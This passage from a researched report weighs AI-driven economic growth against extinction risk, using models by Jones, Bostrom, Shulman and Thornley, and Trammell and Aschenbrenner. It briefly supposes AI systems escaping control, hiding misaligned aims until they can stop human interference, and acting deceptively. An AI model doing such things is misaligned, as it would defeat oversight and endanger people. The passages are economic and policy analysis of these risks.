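| *g* = 5% | No use | No use |
| δ = 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% |
| δ = 2% | No use | No use |

Doubling the value of life, halving growth or doubling the risk is enough to rule out using the AI at all. The size of the effect from changes in the other direction depends on γ. For example, when each year of use becomes safer, a planner with log utility (γ = 1) uses the AI for so much longer that total risk rises. With γ = 2, total risk barely changes.

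The value of life is the best supported of these inputs, but the evidence comes from small risks to individuals. A worker who wants $1,000 more for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying knows that her family and her country would outlive her. Jones treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people instinctively consider extinction worse, and that this would justify lower cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary reason for this instinct, since a species can recover from separate deaths by having more children, but not from a single event that kills everyone.

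Economists have also estimated γ from people's behaviour, such as how they respond to risk and spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic and say that most of the estimates they cite are above 1. At 1.5, Jones's simple model gives about 8 years of use and a total risk of 8%. That is much closer to the result for γ = 2 than for log utility, so the one-in-three gamble depends on a value at the low end of the evidence. Still, nobody has observed how people behave when they are 55 times richer than Americans are now, or when the survival of humanity is at stake. Both models also use a single number for people's attitudes to risk and to unequal consumption over time, and these could differ.

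The 10% growth rate is deliberately optimistic about AI. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, computers and the internet arrived. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks that AI could well speed up growth but that "weak links" will delay the largest gains. A company that can get software instantly still has to wait for parts, permits and human decisions, so growth accelerates sharply only after AI has automated nearly all of these steps. In slides from February 2026, Jones summarizes simulations of this process as showing that growth could explode, "but slowly".

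He has even less evidence for his extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year, which he calls "completely made up". Both are higher than the estimates in most surveys. Informed people disagree about the risk by enough to change how long a planner would run the AI from decades to a few years. At the roughly 0.05% a year implied by the AI researchers' median, a planner with γ = 2 would run it for 34 years and make people 29 times richer, at a total extinction risk of 1.7%. At Evan Hubinger's estimate, equivalent to at least 1% a year, the planner would run it for only a few years.

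The simple model also treats growth and danger as independent, though they may be linked. "Maybe those two things go together," Jones told SIEPR, since an AI clever enough to transform science may also be clever enough to escape control. If growth and danger both double, the planner accepts the same total risk and stops using the AI after half as long. But if growth doubles to 20% and the danger triples to 3% a year, a planner with γ = 2 would use the AI for less than six months.

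Weak links could make the trade-off between growth and extinction risk worse in the early years. According to Jones, AI must take over nearly every link in the chain to bring large benefits, but someone can do great harm by using it to break just one, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology lab. If AI adds only two percentage points to growth at first, a yearly extinction risk above 0.33% would be too high, judged on those years alone. A planner who accepted a higher risk would have to be counting on faster growth later.

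Jones's models also assume that refusing AI is perfectly safe and that the planner cannot make AI less dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) questions the first assumption, because growth can help people pay for protection against existing dangers. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower before doing this calculation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in which safety research can reduce the danger, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a society that can pay to reduce it.

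## How much it would be worth paying to lower the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that someone will build the AI and asks how much society should pay to reduce the danger. His answer depends on the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

### The value of a statistical life

One of these agencies is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on pollution. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

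The $10 million figure is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million, or that a government should refuse to spend $11 million on rescuing a trapped miner. The EPA has proposed calling the figure the "value of mortality risk reduction", because the usual name suggests a price on individual lives.

Economists mostly use wages to estimate how much people value lowering their risk of death. If workers in a dangerous job earn $500 a year more than similar workers in a safer one, and face an extra 1 in 20,000 risk of death each year, their extra pay comes to $10 million per expected death. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety features give similar evidence. Researchers can also ask people directly what they would pay to lower their risk.

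EPA (2024) guidelines recommend a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars for a statistical life, based on 26 estimates that range from $1.3 million to $30 million, 21 from wages and five from surveys. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, and the agency warns that they may reflect outdated attitudes to risk. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, mostly because prices and incomes have risen. The usual $10 million is therefore a little low by current official standards.

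The EPA has partly stopped using such values. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said in a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions that it would no longer put a dollar value on avoided health harms, because doing so conveyed too much certainty. Officials who find the effects of air pollution too uncertain to price would presumably object even more to a dollar figure for AI risk.

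### A 1% risk and the Covid-19 comparison

If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000, but it would protect all the years people have left, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or just under 6% of GDP, which Jones rounds down to 5%. If the danger comes within ten years, the yearly amount doubles.

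These figures are the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. They don't show how much to spend on a programme that might remove a third of it, or none. Jones (2025) calls the simple calculation incomplete for this reason in his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

He also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

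The comparison shows that a rich country can bear a loss of that size when people are frightened, but Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. Much of the loss also came from people staying home to protect themselves from a danger they could see, and paying taxes for AI safety research would feel very different. The 0.3% reflects people who died despite the precautions, whereas the benefit of the precautions was the deaths they prevented.

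At $10 million per life, removing a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 a person, or about 35% of a year's GDP per person. Americans gave up roughly a ninth of that. This may be because no precaution could have saved most of the victims, or because people will pay less to avoid a large risk than the standard value of a life implies.

### What more spending can achieve

Jones's full model adds the missing input, which is how well the money works. Everyone faces a single extinction risk at the end of a period of *T* years. Until then, society spends a share *x* of GDP each year on reducing it. The risk that remains is

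> (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−*ax*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the share of the risk that money could remove, and *a* measures how quickly spending removes it. In the main case δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half and *T* is ten years. Jones also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years would therefore lower the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, so spending another 10% a year would halve the remaining removable risk but lower the total only to 0.625%.

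Each extra dollar spent is also a greater loss, because people have less left to consume. Society should keep spending until the reduction in risk from the last dollar is worth only a dollar. In the main case, that means spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the results when one input is changed at a time.

| Change from the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Extinction risk left |
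|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove four-fifths of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Five years until the danger | 16.9% | 0.78% |
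| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |

Better research methods can reduce the amount worth spending. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because society removes most of that risk sooner. More time also reduces the yearly cost, since twenty years of moderate spending can achieve more than five years of heavy spending.

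None of these cases includes people who are not yet born. When Jones gives them modest weight, equivalent to one future generation the size of today's population, the best amount to spend rises to 29.5%.

### When the right amount is zero

Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of survival. In the main case, it buys about four dollars' worth. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy about 40 cents' worth, and the best amount to spend would be nothing. With Jones's other inputs unchanged, the break-even point is a ten-year risk of about 0.24%. The best amount would also be nothing if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

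The estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament fall on both sides of that point. The AI experts' median was a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.4% per decade, and the best amount to spend is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year. On the same assumption, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, which would justify no spending. But the timing of the risk matters as much as which group is right about its size, because if the superforecasters' whole 0.38% falls within the next ten years, the best amount is again about 5%.

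Jones runs 10 million simulations to account for uncertainty. In each, he draws the risk at random from between 0% and 2%, and the other main inputs from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP, or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, in 65%. Fewer than 2% fall in between, so a small budget is hardly ever best.

When Jones raises the maximum risk to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP and the share of results that are zero falls to 13%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't mean there is a two-in-three chance that spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would be worthwhile.

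### Ordinary cost-benefit rules

Jones models an ideal budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley instead test a list of projects against the rules US agencies already use. They want to show that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future should be a priority.

They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 5%, 3% and 10% respectively, to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

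Their proposals include vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, stronger nuclear inspections and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then make cautious assumptions about what that is worth:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
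2. Among 330 million Americans, it saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion.

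The package therefore passes the test even if nobody else is counted. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest step is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley admit that they don't have room to defend it fully, and that their AI estimates are the most speculative of the three. To support the figure of 0.1 percentage points, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in one of every 1,000. This makes the claim easier to understand but isn't evidence for it. With their cautious inputs, the package has to lower the risk by at least about 0.08 points to pay for itself for living Americans, which leaves little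 room for error. Their less cautious inputs leave much more.

The calculation is also less relevant to AI than it appears from the total, because most of the money would go to biosecurity. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion over the decade. To justify that amount on the cautious assumptions, AI spending would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points. This is a much smaller reduction than the full budget would have to achieve, although nobody can check whether the AI spending would achieve it.

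### Whether a value from small risks still applies

Both arguments take a price people put on small, private risks and apply it to a large risk that everyone shares. The risk in Jones's main case is not far outside the usual range. A 1% risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is the largest yearly reduction the EPA says its rules typically produce.

As risks grow, multiplying the risk by the value of a life soon gives amounts that people can't pay. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million to each person, or almost 12 years of GDP per person. Each dollar people gave up would also hurt more than the last. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) allow for this in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*. They calculate that it would be worth giving up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%, and 41% to avoid a rate of 0.81%. If the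 value rose in proportion to the risk, the second figure would be about 52%. Jones's model of AI spending also takes into account that each further cut in consumption hurts more.

Economists disagree about whether $10 million is too high or too low for a catastrophe. Hammitt, in *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality Risk*, suggests that it may be too high for Covid-19, partly because the disease mostly killed older people and the pandemic reduced incomes. The first reason doesn't apply to AI extinction, which would kill people of all ages. Hammitt also notes that people may pay more to avoid dangers that are dreaded, uncertain and catastrophic, and AI extinction fits that description well. Colmer (2020), in *What is the meaning of (statistical) life?*, thinks estimates of the benefits of Covid-19 measures were probably too low, but doubts that anyone knows by how much.

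It is also unclear how much more or less people would pay for safety they share with everyone else. A worker might pay more for a safety measure that also protected his children. The EPA Science Advisory Board agreed that the values of public and private safety can differ, but found too little evidence to adjust the official figure.

Asking people directly may not show how much lowering the risk is worth to them. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, note that in many surveys the amount people would pay depends too little on how much safer they would be. This may be because the risks are too small to mean anything to them.

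Still, Jones's argument has a weaker part than the value it places on a life. If that value is halved to $5 million, the best amount to spend is still 8.3% of GDP. In the main case, spending nothing is best only if the value falls to about $2.4 million or less, and few of the official estimates are that low.

### What an extra dollar buys

There is much less evidence about what the money would achieve. Jones assumes how quickly spending lowers the risk, and Shulman and Thornley rely on their own judgement. Neither work measures how any AI safety project has changed the chance of extinction. This would be very hard to measure, because researchers can't count the extinctions a project prevented. They can test whether a new method catches more deceptive behaviour in a model, but they would still have to guess how much that matters for human survival.

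Jones also gives a rougher calculation, which makes the much more cautious assumption that raising the safety budget by 1% lowers the risk by only 0.01% of its current level. The best amount to spend is then about 1.8% of GDP. In his main case, a 1% increase from the best amount lowers the risk by 0.275% of its level, about 27 times as much. Without evidence to choose between such assumptions, it is hard to defend spending any particular share of GDP.

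The two works recommend very different sums for AI. Shulman and Thornley's proposals come to about $1 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His modelling suggests at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, though he calls $100 billion easy to justify in his slides. Shulman and Thornley price work that people have already proposed, whereas Jones assumes that useful projects will exist at any budget. But governments would struggle to spend $310 billion well next year if there were too few trained researchers to hire.

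Shulman and Thornley put actual spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million worldwide for 2020. That figure is badly out of date, and spending has probably grown with the industry since then. Any newer total would depend on what counts as reducing catastrophic risk, because the same company team may work on both preventing an AI takeover and making a chatbot more reliable.

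If spending has risen to $1 billion a year, ten times the upper limit Shulman and Thornley gave, it would match what they propose for AI but still be less than a three-hundredth of Jones's 1%. Someone who accepts only Shulman and Thornley's argument would therefore need a current spending figure before concluding that AI safety is still underfunded.

### From spending to slower growth

A strong case for safety spending does not by itself justify slower growth. In Jones's model, AI raises incomes however much society spends on safety, and the spending does not delay the technology. A slowdown would delay the benefits of AI, and it might lower the risk either more or less than research that costs the same.

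The value of a statistical life can still give a rough price for delay. In the toy economy from the start of this report, a one-year delay lowers output by about 2% in every later year. At today's incomes that is $1,700 a person each year, or $68,000 over 40 years, leaving aside growth and discounting. At $10 million per life, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to justify that cost. That is more than two-thirds of a total risk of 1%, which a one-year delay seems unlikely to remove, but only about a fifteenth of a risk of 10%.

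Delay could also make safety spending work better. In Jones's table, twenty years instead of five lowers both the yearly cost and the risk that remains. But he treats the length of that period as fixed, so the model doesn't show how much income people should give up to extend it.

Shulman and Thornley don't extend their argument to a general slowdown. They warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of consumer goods and cures, and they think voters would reject such burdens. Their main example is an extreme case in which a government pays researchers to stay away from technologies with even a very small risk. This example doesn't conflict with polls in which most Americans want AI companies to slow down.

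Some policies would combine spending with delay. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, to pay for safety research. The tax would also make large training runs more expensive, so it would probably slow AI somewhat. To judge the tax, a government would have to count the lost output as well as the research spending, and estimate how much the delay and the research would each lower the risk.

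## What changes the calculation: future people, lives lost to delay, safety bought by growth, and rivals

The calculations so far mostly count people alive today, and assume that life without advanced AI is safe and that a single planner makes the decision. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer more than a better growth forecast would.

### Future people

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. To estimate how many people that could be, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that humans eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, and that 10 billion people could live around each of its roughly 10 trillion stars. Each second of delay in settling it would then prevent more than 10 trillion potential lives.

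Bostrom argued from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny share of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 10 million years to it in expectation. Bostrom concluded that such a reduction would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On the same reasoning, a reduction of a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10,000 years, so slower growth over a decade or two hardly matters.

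The conclusion depends on counting future welfare about as much as present welfare. At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year loses about 1% of its value, so a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth a delay of only about a year. At 3%, it is worth a delay of about four months. Many philosophers reject such discounting because they see no reason a person's suffering should matter less because it happens later.

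But even someone who values all generations equally has to allow for the chance that later ones never exist. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction every year forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years, and a one-point cut in AI risk would be worth about ten years of delay. So Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires both a low discount rate and a future in which the yearly risk falls almost to zero. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, since they can't protect their line of descendants from it by having more children, and that this weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

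Another reply is that nobody loses anything by never being born. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. Bostrom calculated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, and compared that loss in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view would treat extinction risk as very important but still weigh it against other problems. No survey or experiment can show which view is right.

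Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, either. In Jones's model, an AI that increases the population creates lives as well as endangering them. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) calculates that if AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and every extra person counts in full, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's version. If extra people count for less and less as the population grows, the acceptable risk can fall to 8%. The planner who accepts 52% must either use the AI now or never have those extra people, whereas Bostrom's utilitarian can have them later and so loses much less by waiting.

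Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the AI. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to test this, and also let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, Jones's planner would use the AI for 37 years. In one of Houlden's cases, adding growth without AI is enough on its own to cut this to 15 years.

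Houlden then modelled a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI brings 30% growth. The pause raised welfare only when utility had little curvature and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction. The largest gain was 3.3% of the value of the future, while a typical loss was around 0.4%. When the planner could choose the length of the pause, and each year removed about a tenth of the remaining risk, the best choice was five years in one case and 13 in another. A lower discount rate made longer pauses worthwhile.

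These results understated the case for pausing. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for choosing the best pause. It could settle on an answer that was better than similar answers but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was best for some additional input values. Houlden also assumed that risk falls during a pause, and warned that a pause without investment in safety research probably wouldn't reduce it.

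### People who would die during a delay

Around 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. If advanced AI would soon cure most of what kills them, delaying it means that people die who could have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds this argument into a model that counts only people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

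He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. A launch with a 97% risk of extinction would therefore give people 42 more years in expectation (3% of 1,400), slightly more than the 40 they would have without it. Any lower risk would increase their life expectancy further.

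That calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. In the meantime they die at a yearly rate of *m₀*, or 1 in 40, which falls to *m₁*, or 1 in 1,400, after a successful launch. If safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of *r*, life expectancy is highest when people launch once the risk has fallen to

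> (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives a launch risk of 19%, which takes 9.4 years to reach. About a fifth of the people alive today would die of other causes before the launch, but average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

The table applies the formula to other starting points and gives the best number of years to wait.

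| Extinction risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 |
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

When research is fast, people don't need to wait long. When it is slow, waiting achieves so little that they may as well launch unless the starting risk is extreme. Waits are therefore longest when the risk is high and progress is moderate.

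The best delay also differs between people. In the 50% example, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait about four months, while someone with 70 years left would want to wait 14 years. Bostrom also expects people who are poor or ill to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner.

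In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would support a pause before deployment much more than a pause on research today. The plan also assumes that developers can contain a dangerous system while they study it, but the Hugging Face attack came from AI agents that were still being tested.

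The 97% figure is much less robust than the general point that delay leads to deaths. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the limit falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. If success adds 20 years to life expectancy instead of 1,360, the limit falls to 33%. With both changes, it falls to 15%. Bostrom discusses both changes and notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

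Judging a launch by its average outcome raises a further problem. Bostrom says one could interpret the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then pass the test, though hardly anyone would call it acceptable. A government also has duties to people who never agreed to take the risk.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it as support for acceleration even though it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible ethics, but doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. In his preface to the online version, he says he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but set that aside because of length. So Bostrom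 reached different conclusions in 2003 and 2026 mainly because he counted different people. He had already written in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance speed against safety.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. On Bostrom's model, people his age have more to gain than most from an early launch, but Häggström evidently sees the risk differently.

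The argument from lives lost depends most on whether only superintelligence can deliver the medicine. If not, waiting could lead to far fewer deaths. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away, because new treatments need long clinical trials. Trials could also delay treatments invented by a superintelligence, in which case it couldn't save many of the people dying today anyway.

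### Growth that pays for safety

Slower growth could also increase the risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, so halting technological progress isn't safe. Suppose the current stage of technology carries a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction until better defences arrive. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%.

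The speed-up helps even if the next stage is more dangerous, because people also spend less time in that stage. But it helps only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, whatever the speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the danger to fade. As in Jones's model, richer people value survival more highly relative to extra consumption, so they give up a larger share of their income for safety. As a result, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution, which rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once the country can afford to clean up. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. A high γ made Jones's planner reluctant to use a risky AI, and here it also makes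 richer people willing to buy protection.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The yearly risk is about 0.1% today, keeps rising for roughly another 25 years and then falls, which leaves a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Their formulas imply that consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year, because people use much of the growth in technology to reduce risk. They stress that their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technology, since growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

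Their conclusion is about speeding up technology in general, and it can fail when only the dangerous part moves faster. In their example, protective tools and policies improve on a fixed timetable, so accelerating risky technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. By the same logic, slowing the most powerful AI systems while safety research continues at full speed could reduce the total risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier model by Jones in which growth competes with safety for inventors but isn't harmful in itself. Moving inventors from growth to safety would then help without changing the overall pace of science.

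The result also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. In an online discussion of the 2020 draft, one critic expected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the risk would drop almost to zero because nobody would invent anything dangerous. That is plausible for superintelligence, which can't kill anyone until somebody builds it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing faster doesn't change the total risk, while stopping before a dangerous invention avoids its risk altogether. If introducing several inventions at once makes each more dangerous, speed can increase the risk.

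They find that sensible policy can make speed safer even in this case, partly because some protections cover many dangers at once. For example, one programme that checks wastewater for new viruses can cover accidents at a hundred laboratories, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. It isn't clear whether AI safety is more like the monitoring or the equipment. A method for detecting deception might work on every model, or researchers might have to develop a new one for each design.

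The weakest assumption is probably that governments respond well. Carl Shulman, quoted in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the 2020 version treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world. In reality, a country that pays for safety bears the cost while other countries share the benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* also says that a lack of coordination could stop richer societies from reducing the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that slowing technology could lower total risk if policy failed badly and for long enough, and they call for more research on such failures.

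Their December 2025 version concludes that some rate of technological growth minimises total risk, and that this rate is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and survival, so the two conflict only once growth exceeds it. Forecast AI-driven growth of 10% or 30% could be above or below that rate.

Whether delaying advanced AI improves the odds of survival depends on how dangerous AI itself is. If existing dangers carry a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, and advanced AI would remove them all, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. To improve the odds, the delay must lower the risk from AI by more than that. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% could easily believe it would, but a risk of 0.4% is too small to fall by a full point. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argued that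 the case for speed probably fails if the peak danger from AI is high enough. The same commenter suggested spending more on safety while leaving growth alone, which most people worried about extinction were already trying to do.

### Learning about the harms first

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner knows how dangerous each level of technology is. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman consider a society that doesn't, and make a case for slower adoption while that society is still learning about the harms. Extinction is the extreme example, because people can adopt a safe technology late but can't reverse extinction.

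Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone if companies use it widely, and a year of testing would expose half of all lethal systems. Testing before use would lower the risk from 10% to 5%. In the toy economy from earlier sections, a one-year delay was worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, so the tests would need to expose only about one lethal system in 14.

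A delay is worth much less if nobody learns from it. Some harms appear only when millions of people use a system, which favours gradual adoption over a complete halt. But gradual adoption may not reveal the worst danger, since a system with the wrong aims could behave well until it had enough power to stop people from interfering.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a version of his model with safety tests. The best policy there is to choose the launch date based on test results instead of fixing it in advance, so the launch comes early if a system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. His tests are crude, because a pass does little to distinguish a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe, which passes four times out of five, from one with a 10% risk, which passes nine times out of ten. Better tests would make both reckless launches and needless delays less likely, if developers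 were willing to act on bad results.

### The growth-first position

People who put growth first worry mainly that society will give up progress because it notices new risks more readily than long-standing suffering. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should aim for the highest sustainable rate of economic growth, within limits set by human rights. He cares about growth because it compounds. After a century, people are about seven times as rich if growth is 2% a year and about nineteen times as rich if it is 3%. A policy that lowers growth from 3% to 2% may seem to make little difference this year, but it would deprive people's great-grandchildren of most of that wealth.

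Cowen gives the welfare of later generations great weight, as many people who worry about extinction do, and thinks growth is the most reliable way to help them. Growth also pays for medicine, and people who put growth first think it helps protect against disasters. Cowen shared the new version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on his blog and called it "self-recommending", but he didn't say there whether he accepts its conclusions.

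His emphasis on *sustainable* growth leaves room for caution about AI, because extinction would end growth. Someone who cared only about expected future output would accept the toy economy's one-year delay, which lowers later output by about 2%, if it raised the chance of survival by about two percentage points. A supporter of growth could therefore favour a slowdown if they thought AI was very dangerous, but would see it as a serious loss if they thought AI was fairly safe.

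Current accelerationists make the stronger claim that faster development is safer. The newsletter article *AI acceleration*, whose headline calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk", uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to explain why this may be true. It also describes Aschenbrenner's warning that China could gain superintelligence first and use it for authoritarian control. It connects this warning to Toby Ord's "world in chains", in which a global dictatorship uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever.

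Some accelerationists also oppose heavy regulation of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto could be read to mean that society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety. They note that their work doesn't support that view. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because they eventually make such sacrifices.

### Rivals

People who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about Trump's objection that a slowdown would give China an advantage, because they expect different results when one developer slows down.

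Suppose a careful developer would build superintelligence with a 10% risk of extinction, and a careless one with a 20% risk. If only the first system to arrive determines the outcome, and the careful developer is ahead, persuading only that developer to stop raises the risk from 10% to 20%. But if each system poses an independent risk, the total risk when both go ahead is 28%, and stopping the careful developer lowers it to 20%. The objection about rivals is therefore strongest when one system would quickly gain control over all later ones, and weaker when many companies release dangerous systems one after another.

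A leader can also slow down without giving up the lead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. In early 2026 he thought that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a few months.

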